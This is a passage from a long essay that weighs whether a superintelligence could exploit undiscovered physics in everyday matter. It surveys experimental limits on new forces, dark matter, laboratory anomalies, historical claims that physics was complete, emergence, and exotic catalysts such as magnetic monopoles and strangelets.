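A force a billion times stronger than gravity would still be feeble, because gravity between two protons is about 10³⁶ times weaker than their electrical repulsion. Two touching cells, each ten micrometres across and weighing a billionth of a gram, attract each other gravitationally with a force of about 7 × 10⁻²⁵ newtons. A force a billion times stronger would be 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ newtons, which is thousands of times less than the pull of one of the motor proteins that carry cargo inside a cell.

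Building a bigger machine would not help much in exploiting an unknown force. Gravity becomes noticeable because its range is unlimited, so every atom in the Earth adds to the pull. If a force reaches only one micrometre, material deeper than that inside an object adds almost nothing. At ranges long enough for all the parts of a large machine to contribute, experiments have already ruled out a new force as strong as gravity.

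Relative to electromagnetism, the limit is loosest at the width of an atom, where it is much looser than the estimate of 10⁻²⁰ for corrections from heavy particles. Still, a millionth of the energy of a carbon bond is only about 4 × 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and the random motion of molecules at room temperature involves energies about ten thousand times larger. A difference that small might be detectable with spectroscopy but wouldn't be noticeable in chemistry.

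A force might also act on some materials and not others, so an experiment with platinum could miss it. Such a force would have few ways to escape detection, however, because ordinary matter consists of electrons, protons and neutrons, in proportions that differ between elements. Smith, Hoyle and colleagues (1999), in *Short-range tests of the equivalence principle*, rotated three tons of uranium around a balance that held pieces of copper and lead. If a new force acted differently on the two metals, they would accelerate towards the uranium at different rates. The researchers found no difference, with an uncertainty of about three parts in a billion of the gravitational acceleration.

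Gravity might also be stronger than expected at short distances, as it would be if space had extra dimensions too small to see. With two extra dimensions, the gravitational energy between two masses would grow as 1/r³ instead of 1/r below some distance. Murata and colleagues report that a torsion balance experiment in China limits this distance to under 11 micrometres, and that LHC data limit it to under 4. Even if it were 4 micrometres, gravity between two particles an atom's width apart would be about two billion times its normal strength, which is still only around 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism.

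All these experiments assume that the force from an object is the sum of the forces from its particles. Carroll admits that a force could instead depend on how the particles are arranged, so that a brain might produce it but a cantaloupe made of the same particles would not. A torsion balance with metal discs would not detect such a force. The force would violate locality, one of the assumptions behind effective field theory, and Carroll says that as far as he knows nobody has investigated it carefully, partly because there is so little reason to expect it. It is one of the few remaining kinds of new physics that a superintelligence might find in ordinary matter.

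### Dark matter and the event of June 2023

The largest known gap in the Core Theory is dark matter, which makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe, according to SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026). Leading candidates include weakly interacting massive particles, or WIMPs, which would occasionally hit an atomic nucleus. LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), a detector with ten tonnes of liquid xenon nearly a mile underground in South Dakota, is designed to detect these collisions.

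On 1 September 2026 the LZ team reported an event it could not easily explain. The detector recorded the event on 16 June 2023, when a nucleus recoiled with about 248,000 electronvolts of energy. Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) gives the significance as 2.6 standard deviations, meaning known background processes would produce something this unusual about 0.5 per cent of the time. Particle physicists normally require five standard deviations to claim a discovery, and the team is not claiming one. If the event was a WIMP, the particle probably has a mass of at least 200 billion electronvolts.

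That 0.5 per cent is not the probability that the event was background. *Has LZ seen a WIMP?* (telescoper, 2026) points out that a signal unlikely to come from known backgrounds is not necessarily likely to come from a WIMP. Dark matter searches have produced false alarms before, and there may be backgrounds that nobody has thought of. The review *Hunting dark matter* (November 2026) calls the event intriguing but in need of further investigation.

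If WIMPs can hit the quarks in a xenon nucleus, crossing symmetry implies that colliding quarks should sometimes produce WIMPs, so collider data provide an independent check. Anwar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *One Event, Two Frontiers*, worked out what an LHC search for single jets with missing momentum implies for the LZ event. If an effective field theory is still valid at the collider's energies, the LHC data exclude WIMPs lighter than about a trillion electronvolts for most of the interactions they considered, but heavier WIMPs remain possible.

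If the event does turn out to be dark matter, it would be one of the most important discoveries in the history of physics, but the particles would barely affect ordinary matter. *Dark Matter at the Kinematic Edge* (2026) reports one event in 2.84 tonne-years of LZ data. If a human body interacted with these particles as often as the same mass of xenon, a nucleus in it would recoil about once every forty years. Other kinds of dark matter would make electrons recoil, but *Search for New Physics via Low-Energy Electron Recoils* (2025) found nothing beyond the expected background in 4.2 tonne-years of LZ data.

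### Neutrino masses and dark energy

The original Standard Model gave neutrinos no mass, but experiments show that they change from one kind to another as they travel, which requires at least two of the three kinds to have mass. That mass might come from new particles or from the extra term in the Core Theory that Weinberg favoured. In 2025 the KATRIN experiment in Germany, which studies the decay of radioactive hydrogen, set an upper limit of 0.45 electronvolts on the masses, about a millionth of the electron's. Because neutrinos barely interact with ordinary matter, how they get their mass has no noticeable effect on ordinary matter.

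Dark energy is whatever is making the universe expand faster and faster. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening. The evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which observations of exploding stars the team added. Later that year, other astronomers recalibrated one set of these observations and lowered the top figure to 3.2.

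If dark energy does change, it is probably a new field that would have to be added to the Core Theory. But dark energy is sparse. A volume the size of the Earth contains about 6 × 10¹¹ joules of it, roughly what a large power station produces in ten minutes. The field would also have to be extremely light, so any force it exerted on ordinary matter would have a very long range. Experiments already limit such forces to far below the strength of gravity.

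### Anomalies in the laboratory

For years the most famous disagreement between the Standard Model and a laboratory experiment concerned the muon, a heavier relative of the electron that decays in about two millionths of a second. Its magnetism seemed slightly stronger than theory predicted. In June 2025 Fermilab, the American particle-physics laboratory, published its final measurement of the small quantity known as g−2, with a precision of 127 parts per billion. A few days earlier, a large group of theorists had published a new prediction that agrees with the measurement. The new prediction relies on supercomputer calculations of the strong force, whereas the old one relied on collider data that now conflict with one another. Theorists still have to explain that conflict, but there is no longer clear evidence of a new particle. Even the old discrepancy was only about 2.5 parts per billion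 of the muon's total magnetism, and ordinary matter contains no muons.

Another puzzle is how long neutrons last outside a nucleus. When physicists trap neutrons and count those that remain, they get an average lifetime of about 878 seconds. When they count the decays in a beam of neutrons, they get about 888. One of the methods may contain an undiscovered error, or about one free neutron in a hundred may turn into something invisible, which only the first method would register. That would be new physics, but the neutrons in stable nuclei do not decay, so tables and people would be unaffected.

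Among the reported anomalies, a possible particle called X17 would come closest to everyday matter. In 2016 physicists in Hungary reported that certain excited nuclei emitted pairs of electrons and positrons at unexpected angles, as if a particle of about 17 million electronvolts had formed and then decayed. An experiment in Switzerland found no sign of it in 2024. One in Italy found a weak excess near the right mass in 2025, at less than two standard deviations once the researchers accounted for the range of masses they had searched. X17 would fall well within Carroll's everyday-life regime, so its discovery would show that the list of known particles in that regime is incomplete. But it would decay almost at once, and its force would reach only about the width of a large nucleus, thousands of times less than the distances at which electrons interact in chemistry.

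## Have physicists not been wrong about this before?

Someone can accept every measurement described so far and still distrust the conclusion, because people have reached it before on weaker evidence. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow raised this objection to Carroll in *Physics of Everday Life*, a 2019 post on the blog Computational Complexity. He suspects that leading thinkers in many past eras would have said they knew the laws of everyday life. The ancient Greeks probably thought so, and so did physicists after Newton.

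The objection is strongest if the physicists who were wrong before were being reasonable. By 1850 physicists had tested Newton's mechanics for more than 150 years on planets, pendulums and cannonballs. Quantum mechanics governed every table and candle they used, and they didn't notice. If intelligent people could handle ordinary matter for centuries without suspecting that they lacked its basic laws, our own sense that nothing is missing may be weak evidence.

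### What Kelvin, Michelson and Jolly said

People who make this objection usually quote three physicists. The most famous line, "There is nothing new to be discovered in physics now", is attributed to a lecture Lord Kelvin gave in 1900, but Passon (2021), in *Kelvin's clouds*, reports that it appears neither there nor in anything else Kelvin wrote. In the lecture, Kelvin described two "clouds" over physics. One was the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. The other was a theorem about how heat energy spreads among a molecule's motions, which gave wrong answers for gases. He called the first cloud "very dense" and spent 45 paragraphs on the second. Relativity later resolved the first problem and quantum mechanics resolved the second, so Kelvin had picked out two of the most important problems in physics. All thirteen accounts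 of the lecture that Passon found in textbooks and popular books contained mistakes.

Albert Michelson came much closer to saying what people attribute to Kelvin. In his 1894 Chicago address, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, he said that "most of the grand underlying principles have now been firmly established", though he began by warning that it is never safe to assume physics has no more marvels in store. He was bolder in a 1903 book, writing that physicists had discovered all the more important fundamental laws and that the chance of new discoveries ever replacing them was "exceedingly remote". He expected very precise measurements to reveal further laws, but only ones that would explain apparent exceptions to the old laws without overthrowing them. When the book came out, physicists had known about radioactivity for seven years. Within another 25 years, they had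 replaced Newton's mechanics with quantum mechanics at the scale of atoms.

The third physicist is Philipp von Jolly, who supposedly told the young Max Planck that only "a few unimportant holes" remained to fill. Quote Investigator's *Quote Origin* concludes that this wording is a later paraphrase. Planck told the story himself in a 1924 lecture, which appears in his collected talks, *Vorträge und Erinnerungen* (Planck, 1949). He recalled Jolly describing physics as nearly mature and likely to take its final form soon, with perhaps a speck of dust or a bubble left to examine here and there. Planck added that physicists already had some troubling puzzles, including the ether and the newly discovered cathode rays, which later turned out to be streams of electrons.

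Some physicists in the late 19th century thought their science was essentially complete, but the historian Helge Kragh (2012) says in *A Sense of Crisis* that this was hardly the general view. *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (Montambaux, 2026) collects the original quotations. Robert Millikan recalled that his flatmates teased him in 1894 for sticking to a "dead subject", but James Clerk Maxwell had argued in an 1871 lecture against the idea that physicists had only more decimal places left to measure. The anecdotes are therefore weaker evidence than people assume. The objection doesn't depend on them, however, because physicists in 1880 lacked quantum mechanics regardless of how complete they thought physics was.

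### The philosophers' version

Philosophers of science have turned the objection into two general arguments. In his 1981 argument, known as the pessimistic induction, Larry Laudan listed theories that were successful in their day but relied on things that do not exist, such as the ether and caloric, a fluid that was supposed to carry heat. He argued that because so many successful theories turned out to be false, the success of our own is poor evidence that they are true. Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced theirs, even though the evidence they had would have supported those theories just as well. He concluded that scientists today are probably also missing such alternatives.

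Laudan's argument bears more on what the world consists of than on what anyone can build. Physicists abandoned the ether, but they still use Maxwell's equations to design radio antennas. A columnist on the website Science 2.0 imagines a mid-nineteenth-century physicist promising that Newton's force of gravity would never be replaced, as it later was by Einstein's curved space and time. The columnist admits that Newton's law was still good enough to send people to the Moon, but objects that physics is about unifying theories as well as making predictions. That is a fair criticism of Carroll's claim that the present picture will never be drastically modified. But a new theory lets a machine do something new only if it predicts different behavior for the matter in the machine. If electrons turn out to be made of something stranger but still behave in exactly the same way, nobody gains a new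 capability.

Laudan's defenders could reply that the physicists of 1880 had a different problem, because their laws worked for cannonballs but they had none for nuclei. The induction should therefore use past claims to have a complete list of particles and forces, and there are surprisingly few of those. Newton's mechanics describes how an object responds to the forces on it, without listing those forces. Carroll's claim comes with a list of particles and forces and a stated range of energies, and no earlier generation had anything comparable.

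Stanford's argument is harder to answer, but effective field theory answers part of it. Physicists don't have to imagine every possible deeper theory, because any theory that satisfies Weinberg's four assumptions should look like a quantum field theory at low energies. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* (Castellani, 2000) describes a view that physicists will never reach a final theory and will only keep finding new effective theories beneath the old ones. Carroll's claim would hold even then, because each effective theory would still work in its own range. Stanford could still say that the four assumptions reflect the limits of what physicists can currently imagine. But an unconceived alternative would undermine Carroll's argument only if it violated at least one of those assumptions in ordinary matter.

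### Were the gaps visible in 1880?

Carroll challenges doubters to name an everyday fact that conflicts with the known laws of physics. He replies that in 1900 they could have named sunlight or the solidity of tables, but that nothing meets the challenge today. The blog post *We Know All the Laws Underlying Everyday Phenomena*, by Capitalist Imperialist Pig, argues that this reply works for 1900 but not for 1880. Physicists in 1880 did not fully understand sunlight or solid matter either, but they had little reason to think that understanding them would require new laws. The blogger still thinks Carroll is probably right.

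The history of three everyday things shows how far this rejoinder holds. For sunlight, the first sign of missing physics was a disagreement between physics and geology, well before 1880. Croll's *Probable Origin and Age of the Sun* reported in 1877 that most people now accepted Hermann von Helmholtz's theory that the Sun gets its heat by shrinking under its own gravity. Shrinking to its present size would have released enough energy for roughly twenty million years of sunlight. In 1862 Kelvin had concluded that the Sun had probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years, but Darwin had estimated that a single landscape in southern England was 300 million years old. Kelvin thought the geologists were wrong, although he allowed that the Sun might have a longer future if there were "sources now unknown to us". AIP's *Kelvin, Wenner, and the Ages of the Sun and the Earth* describes how the discovery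 of radioactivity later called the age calculations into question.

The heat capacity of air was an even clearer warning. According to the theorem behind Kelvin's second cloud, heat energy spreads equally among all the ways a molecule can store it. A molecule of two atoms has seven: three for moving through space, two for rotating and two for vibrating. Each adds R/2 to the heat needed to warm a standard quantity of gas by one degree, where R is a constant, so the total should be 7R/2. Montambaux notes that the measured value is about 5R/2, as if the molecules didn't vibrate at all, and that Maxwell was studying the discrepancy by 1859. The speed of sound depends on the same quantity, and at room temperature the theorem gives about 329 metres per second, while the measured speed is 343. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1907. Vibrational energy comes in whole units, and collisions at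 room temperature are usually too weak to supply even one.

The reply is correct about tables. A physicist in 1880 could measure the hardness of wood but had no theory from which to calculate it. Physicists could see the problem only after they found the electron in 1897 and the nucleus in 1911. They could then calculate from Maxwell's equations that an electron circling a nucleus should radiate away its energy and crash into the nucleus within about a hundred-billionth of a second.

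The example of the table shows that a lack of known conflicts means little when a theory takes the properties of matter as given. The Core Theory takes far less as given. In principle, the hardness, colour and melting point of any material follow from quantum mechanics, the mass and charge of the electron, and the properties of the nuclei. If physicists are overlooking something today the way they overlooked the solidity of tables, it is probably among the facts they still take as given.

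Science 2.0 gives the example of eggs, which break but never unbreak because the early universe was extraordinarily orderly. Carroll says in a book on the subject that nobody knows why it was. One of the most familiar features of everyday life therefore depends on something unexplained at the Big Bang. This is a fair point about explanation, but the orderly beginning is an initial condition in Wigner's sense, so knowing how it came about would not change what the atoms in a broken egg do now.

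Fortnow adds that everyday life keeps expanding. His own includes computer chips and satellite navigation, which has to allow for relativity. He asks whether knowing more physics might let us do more, such as teleport. But Carroll's regime is a range of energies and similar conditions, so new devices don't expand it. The electrons in a chip have energies of a few electronvolts or less. Newton's and Maxwell's theories already failed at those energies in 1880, whereas physicists have tested the Core Theory there in great detail. New physics at much higher energies might still become useful, but that is a separate question.

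### What entitles anyone to speak of a regime?

Carroll's argument uses energy to mark where the Core Theory can be trusted. In *Spacetime emergence*, Mike Schneider (2024) distinguishes two ways of finding such a boundary. In a top-down effective theory, physicists already have the complete theory and derive its low-energy part. In the 1930s, for example, Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues worked out how low-energy photons scatter off one another without treating electrons explicitly. Luu and Meißner (2019) report in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* that a full calculation with electrons, done in 1951, agreed with the earlier result at low energies.

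The Core Theory is a bottom-up effective theory. Nobody has the complete theory, so physicists fit the low-energy part to experiments and assign everything unknown to some other regime. Schneider points out that they lack an underlying theory to justify talking about regimes, which invites the question "regimes of what?" He does not object to treating general relativity as an effective theory, but he is concerned that effective descriptions leave out the overall shape of space and time.

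This doubt is relevant to ordinary matter only if the Core Theory fails at some boundary other than high energy, such as a certain number or arrangement of particles. Fermi's theory of beta decay, which was also bottom-up, offers some reassurance. Once physicists knew about the W boson, they could confirm that the theory worked at low energies and failed at high ones, as expected. A general doubt about boundaries gives nobody a capability because it doesn't identify any new effect, but Carroll lists three loopholes in his argument that identify specific ones.

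### Forces that depend on arrangement

One is the force mentioned earlier that would violate locality by depending on how an object's particles are arranged. Hardly anyone has looked for it, but there is much indirect evidence against it. Chemists have made many millions of different molecules, and engineers build chips with billions of precisely arranged parts that work as designed. A large effect that appeared in many arrangements would probably have interfered with some of these molecules or chips, but a small effect, or one that required a very unusual arrangement, could have escaped notice.

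This loophole would be the most useful one for a superintelligence. Anyone who could place atoms at will could switch on a new force by building the right object, without an accelerator. But there are astronomically many possible arrangements, and there is no theory for choosing which ones to try.

### Patterns in quantum chance

The second loophole concerns measurement. Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probability of each result, which physicists calculate from its amplitude using the Born rule, and they treat the result as otherwise random. Carroll notes that results might instead follow a subtle pattern that favours particular outcomes, an idea studied mostly in the hope of explaining consciousness.

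If so, the results of quantum experiments should sometimes depart from the Born rule, or successive results should be correlated in ways that chance doesn't explain. Physicists check this whenever they count radioactive decays or photons, and the rule has held up. But most of these experiments involve simple systems, so they might not reveal a pattern that occurs only in brains.

Anyone who could control the pattern would gain spectacular capabilities. Two particles can be entangled, so that the results of measuring them are linked however far apart they are. This can't normally carry a message, because nobody can choose the result at either end. An experimenter who could choose it could signal faster than light. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also proved in 2005 that a quantum computer whose user could select its results could solve a huge class of problems that appear to be out of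 reach for ordinary quantum computers. Neither power would come from a pattern that nobody could control. Powers this extreme are a reason to doubt the loophole, since they would conflict with relativity as well as the Born rule.

### Strong emergence

Some physicists who study solids and liquids doubt that the laws for particles determine everything that large collections of particles do. Barbara Drossel makes the case in detail in *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019). Emergence is weak if the laws for the particles fully account for the behaviour of the whole, and strong if the whole has properties that those laws do not contain. If emergence is strong, the whole also affects its parts, so an electron in a crystal would respond to something missing from the equations for electrons.

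Several of Drossel's arguments concern what physicists can derive. She quotes the Nobel laureate Anthony Leggett, who says that nobody has come close to deriving Ohm's law, the simple rule for electrical resistance, without extra assumptions chosen with the answer in mind. Physicists have even "proved" the law in general and then found that superconductors don't obey it. She adds that calculating how the quantum state of just 1,000 particles changes would take more information than the universe contains, so nobody can ever test the belief that the laws for particles determine everything. These limits on what people can show are real, but they would exist even if emergence were weak, so we can't use them to tell whether it is weak or strong.

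Her argument from measurement is stronger. If quantum mechanics applies to everything, a large object should often end up in a combination of several positions, and we never see this. Leggett and Drossel conclude that quantum mechanics must break down somewhere between atoms and people. Other physicists keep the same equations for objects of all sizes and reinterpret them, for instance by supposing that every outcome happens in its own branch of reality. Drossel rejects such interpretations because she thinks science should describe a single objective history. Experiments have not found a breakdown so far. In 2019, physicists in Vienna showed that molecules of about 2,000 atoms still behave as quantum waves.

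Luu and Meißner defend weak emergence and argue that strong emergence is no worthier than astrology because it has produced no testable predictions. That is harsh, and their own position is also hard to test, because they say that facts about large systems follow in principle from the laws for the parts but admit that deducing them may be impossible in practice. The evidence still favours them, because the laws hold up in small systems, where physicists can check them, and nobody has found a size at which new rules begin. Even Robert Laughlin and David Pines, whom Drossel cites in her support, accept that the basic equation for electrons and nuclei agrees with experiment in minute detail when there are only a few particles.

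History also provides inductive evidence against strong emergence. In the early twentieth century, some British philosophers argued that chemistry needed its own laws, but quantum mechanics then explained the periodic table. Drossel replies that her argument is based on the nature of large systems, not on ignorance, but the philosophers probably thought their argument wasn't based on ignorance either.

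If she is right, some materials could have useful properties that no calculation from the laws for particles would predict. Engineers could still use these properties once someone found them. Physicists discovered superconductors in 1911, for example, but didn't explain them until 1957. Strong emergence would give a superintelligence more to discover, but it would have to find these properties by experiment, which would make its advantage in calculation less useful.

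### Minds outside physics

Carroll also assumes physicalism, the view that everything in the world is physical. If minds are non-physical and can act on matter, his conclusion fails, because a non-physical cause would have to move something in the brain, such as a charged atom crossing the membrane of a nerve cell, in a way that the Core Theory does not predict. If minds are non-physical but have no effect on matter, the theory's equations still hold and a superintelligence would have nothing to exploit.

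Carroll thinks anyone who believes in such an influence should say exactly how it changes the equations and what happens to the conservation of energy. Physiologists can explain nerve signals by the flow of charged atoms, and have not found any atoms that break the known laws. Nobody has tracked every charged atom in a living brain, so this evidence comes from studying typical parts.

Even if this loophole is real, it might be of no use to an AI. Engineers design computer chips so that every transistor follows known physics, and they treat anything else as a fault. The new influence might exist only in living brains, and an AI would then have to work through people or animals to use it.

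## Could physics beyond everyday conditions become a technology?

Carroll's argument covers what matter does under ordinary conditions, but engineers can create more extreme ones. The LHC already collides protons at energies more than 10,000 times his upper limit for everyday life. So someone could accept his argument about tables and brains and still expect a superintelligence to exploit new physics in a machine that creates the right conditions.

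Carroll expects new technology to keep coming from cleverer ways of handling particles and forces that physicists already know. He writes that the last advance in fundamental physics to find a use in technology was arguably the 1947 discovery of the pion, a short-lived particle that helps to hold nuclei together. Even quantum computers rely on laws that are well over half a century old. He argues that the particles still to be found either require multi-billion-dollar accelerators and decay within zeptoseconds (a zeptosecond is 10⁻²¹ seconds), or interact with matter too weakly for anybody to manipulate them usefully.

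### Has anything since the pion been useful?

The pion itself is a modest example. Doctors in the United States, Canada and Switzerland tried treating cancer with pion beams from the 1970s to the 1990s and then gave up.

The best exception to Carroll's claim involves the muon, which physicists discovered before the pion. In 1957 they found that the weak force distinguishes left from right, which is why the positron from a decaying muon tends to fly off along the direction of the muon's spin. Researchers now implant muons in magnets, superconductors and battery materials, and work out the magnetic field inside from the directions of the positrons. This method depends on the 1957 discovery, so Carroll's date of 1947 is ten years too early if laboratory instruments count as technology.

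Neutrinos, first detected in 1956, are a weaker exception. In 2012 a team at Fermilab used a neutrino beam to send the word "neutrino" through 240 metres of rock, at about one bit every ten seconds. Almost any other method of communication would be cheaper and faster.

These exceptions are too small to overturn Carroll's historical pattern. His forecast has a larger gap because it leaves out new particles that are extremely rare, which his own argument allows. A stable particle that acts strongly on matter could have escaped notice because there are hardly any nearby and no accelerator can make one. An engineer who could make or collect such particles would make them less scarce nearby.

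### Monopoles that destroy protons

Every known magnet has two poles, and cutting it in half produces two smaller magnets. A magnetic monopole would be a particle with only one pole. Dirac showed in 1931 that monopoles would explain why electric charge comes in whole units. In 1974 Gerard 't Hooft and Alexander Polyakov independently found that grand unified theories, which treat the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as aspects of a single force, require monopoles to exist. *Magnetic monopoles* (Mitsou, 2026) puts the mass of these monopoles at about 10²⁴ electronvolts or more.

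Nobody has confirmed a grand unified theory, and the evidence for one is indirect. Wilczek (2016), in *Theory Vision, LHCP 2016*, notes that the strengths of the three forces nearly meet when physicists extrapolate them to very high energies. They meet well, at about 2 × 10²⁵ electronvolts, if he includes the particles predicted by supersymmetry, but nobody has found any of those particles.

These theories also treat quarks and leptons as different states of one kind of particle. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that, as a result, the field around a monopole could turn quarks into leptons. A proton that hit the monopole would turn into a positron and other light particles, and the monopole would survive and could destroy another proton. Nearly all of the proton's mass would become energy, so a kilogram of matter would yield about a thousand times as much energy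 as the fission of a kilogram of uranium.

Physicists originally expected this to be extremely rare. According to *Non-collider searches for stable massive particles* (2014), a monopole's core presents a target of only about 10⁻⁵⁸ square centimetres. Rubakov and Callan found that the effective target is about 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres, which is typical of the strong force, and that it grows as the particles move more slowly.

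*Bring Your Own Instanton* (Csáki, Kiriliuk and colleagues, 2026) explains that the size of the core doesn't matter because the quarks change into leptons well outside it. Processes of this type are normally suppressed by a factor of e^(−8π²/g²), where g is the strength of the unified force. For a typical value of g² = 0.3, this factor is about 10⁻¹¹⁴. Near a monopole it disappears, and at ordinary energies the process is as likely as quantum mechanics allows for a head-on collision.

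A stable monopole would be an exception to the reasoning behind Carroll's tiny corrections. The heavier a particle is, the weaker its influence when it appears only as a brief intermediate step, like the W boson in beta decay. But a stable monopole in a tank of water would be there the whole time, so its great mass would not weaken its effect on the protons around it.

Physicists are still working out what happens when a single electron hits a monopole, because calculations seem to produce fractions of particles. *Monopole catalysis with massive fermions* (2026) describes Callan's interpretation, in which the fractions are averages over two possible outcomes. Strong catalysis may not occur in every grand unified theory. *Searches for magnetic monopoles and others stable massive particles* (2019) adds that monopoles of intermediate mass would not catalyse proton decay, and that positively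 charged monopoles would do so much less often because they would repel protons.

If strong catalysis occurs with a target size of 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres, a monopole in water would destroy about 18 million protons and neutrons per second and release roughly three milliwatts. A one-gigawatt power station would need about 400 billion monopoles, which would weigh around seven kilograms if each had a mass of 10²⁵ electronvolts.

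Finding that many monopoles looks hopeless. Physicists have passed Moon rocks, meteorites, seawater and other samples through superconducting loops, in which a monopole would leave a lasting current. Mitsou reports an upper limit of about one monopole per 10²⁹ protons and neutrons, or one per 170 kilograms. MACRO, a large underground detector in Italy, looked for monopoles arriving from space. Its results imply that at most about two a year pass through an area the size of a football pitch.

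The limits are far stricter for monopoles that would be useful as catalysts, and they tighten as catalysis gets stronger. Monopoles trapped in the Sun would destroy protons there, and some of the energy would escape as neutrinos. Physicists searched for these neutrinos with Super-Kamiokande, a detector in Japan containing 50,000 tonnes of water. If catalysis is as strong as assumed above and monopoles move at a typical speed of a thousandth of the speed of light, the resulting limit allows only a few thousand a year to pass through the entire Earth.

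There may be no magnetic monopoles within reach. Many cosmologists think the universe expanded enormously in its first moments, which would have spread any monopoles so thinly that they would be almost impossible to find. The most famous candidate came on 14 February 1982, when a superconducting loop at Stanford University registered a jump in current of the size expected from a monopole. Larger detectors never confirmed it, and a mechanical disturbance could have caused the jump.

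### The price of one monopole

An engineer who couldn't find monopoles would have to make them. A mass of 10²⁵ electronvolts corresponds to 1.6 million joules, or about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, enough to bring five litres of water to the boil. Because magnetic charge can't appear from nothing, the monopole would need a partner of the opposite charge. Making the pair would take about 0.9 kilowatt-hours, an amount of electricity that costs less than a cup of coffee in most countries.

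The difficulty is concentrating all of this energy in one microscopic event, since a speeding bullet spreads its energy over many particles. Making one pair of monopoles takes about 1.5 × 10¹² times the energy of an LHC collision. A ring with the LHC's magnets would have to be about four light-years around to supply that much, and the protons would radiate away their energy long before they reached that energy level.

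A grand unified monopole is a large, orderly arrangement of fields, so colliding particles two at a time would almost certainly fail to produce one, even in a machine with enough energy. Mitsou gives the suppression factor as e^(−4/α), or about 10⁻²³⁸, where α is about 1/137 and measures the strength of electromagnetism.

A cleverer method might avoid this suppression. *Creation of Magnetic Monopoles in Classical Scattering* (2016) considers colliding waves that each contain many particles. *Creating kinks with quantum mediation* (2023) studies a much simpler model and suggests that intense beams would work better than very energetic ones. A strong enough magnetic field could also create monopole pairs from empty space.

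A superintelligence might develop these ideas much further than physicists have. But it would still have to concentrate 10²⁵ electronvolts in a region about 10⁻²⁹ centimetres across, more than 10¹⁵ times narrower than a proton. No known technology comes anywhere near that. At three milliwatts, each monopole would take almost 20 years to produce as much energy as its own mass contains, even if making it wasted no energy.

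### Heavy particles that catalyse fusion

Physicists have already demonstrated one exotic catalyst for nuclear fusion, the muon. Hydrogen nuclei normally repel each other too strongly to fuse. When a muon replaces an electron in a hydrogen molecule, it draws the nuclei about 200 times closer together because it is about 200 times heavier than the electron, and they fuse even at room temperature. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) calls this the first unambiguous demonstration of catalytic nuclear fusion.

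Muon-catalysed fusion does not produce useful power. Akhmedov (2021), in *Nuclear Fusion Catalyzed by Doubly Charged Scalars*, explains that the muon has about a one per cent chance of sticking to the helium nucleus after each fusion. It therefore catalyses only about a hundred fusions, which release 1.7 billion electronvolts. Making and handling a muon takes at least five times as much energy.

Akhmedov proposes a better catalyst, a hypothetical particle called X that has twice the electron's charge and perhaps a thousand times the mass of a proton. Several extensions of the Standard Model include such particles, and in some versions they are stable. The cycle would work as follows:

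1. X enters liquid deuterium, slows down and captures two deuterium nuclei within about a ten-billionth of a second.
2. The nuclei are now only about seven millionths of a nanometre from X, so they fuse almost instantly.
3. X usually comes free and starts again. If it sticks to a helium nucleus, it can still capture more deuterium, and further fusion usually releases it.
4. The cycle ends only when X sticks to a lithium nucleus.

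That last step is so rare that each X could catalyse about 3.5 billion cycles and release about a hundredth of a joule. This would take around 100 seconds, so the average power would be a tenth of a milliwatt. Ten trillion X particles could therefore run a one-gigawatt power station, and together they would weigh about as much as a single monopole.

A pair of X particles with the mass Akhmedov assumes would take at least two trillion electronvolts or so to make, and one X would release 35,000 times as much before it got stuck. But only about one LHC collision in 10¹⁴ would be expected to produce a suitable pair, so the accelerator would waste nearly all its energy. Stripping an X from lithium would take only a billionth of the energy the X had released, so engineers could keep reusing it. Even so, Akhmedov calculates that an X would have to last at least 30,000 years to release as much energy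 as was used to make it.

Mining might be cheaper. If X particles survived from the early universe, some could still be attached to atoms in rocks and water. Akhmedov estimates that extracting them from granite would pay off if there were more than about two per 10¹⁶ molecules. Searches of ordinary water have ruled out concentrations far below that for particles of up to about 1.2 trillion electronvolts. For masses between 10 trillion and 100,000 trillion electronvolts, the limit is much weaker, at about 60 per 10¹⁶, so a useful supply could still exist. *Long-lived doubly charged scalars in the left-right symmetric model* (2024) also concludes that useful amounts remain possible above 1.2 trillion electronvolts.

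The LHC's ATLAS experiment also reported an excess of particles that left unusually large amounts of energy in the detector. Akhmedov notes that doubly charged particles could explain the excess, but at 3.3 standard deviations, it falls well short of a discovery.

Of all the exotic catalysts, X seems the most plausible as a technology. It would require no higher energies than physicists have already reached, and a more efficient way of making it could turn it from a laboratory curiosity into a power source. The main uncertainty is whether it exists. No experimental result needs X to explain it, and if X does not exist, even a superintelligence could not build a reactor that uses it.

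### Strange matter

Ordinary nuclei contain two types of quark, up and down. A third type, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter containing all three types might still be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Ordinary nuclei would not become this matter by themselves, because many of their quarks would have to turn into strange quarks at the same moment.

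A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State, four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, reviewed whether it could produce a dangerous one. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* describes what could happen if a strangelet had a negative charge. It would attract a nucleus, absorb it and release energy. The added protons would make the strangelet positive, but it would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus. In principle, this process could release energy from any kind of matter. It might also be impossible to stop, since the review found no absolute barrier to the strangelet's growth. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and be harmless.

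This could happen at a collider only if large amounts of strange matter are stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) last long enough to grow, the stable form is negatively charged, and collisions can produce such a lump. Jaffe and colleagues consider each of these unlikely. Collisions are much too hot to form something so loosely bound, and a negative strangelet needs an especially large number of strange quarks. By a deliberately generous estimate, a strangelet with the mass of about 20 protons and a single negative charge would appear once in 10⁴⁶ collisions. They expected RHIC to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

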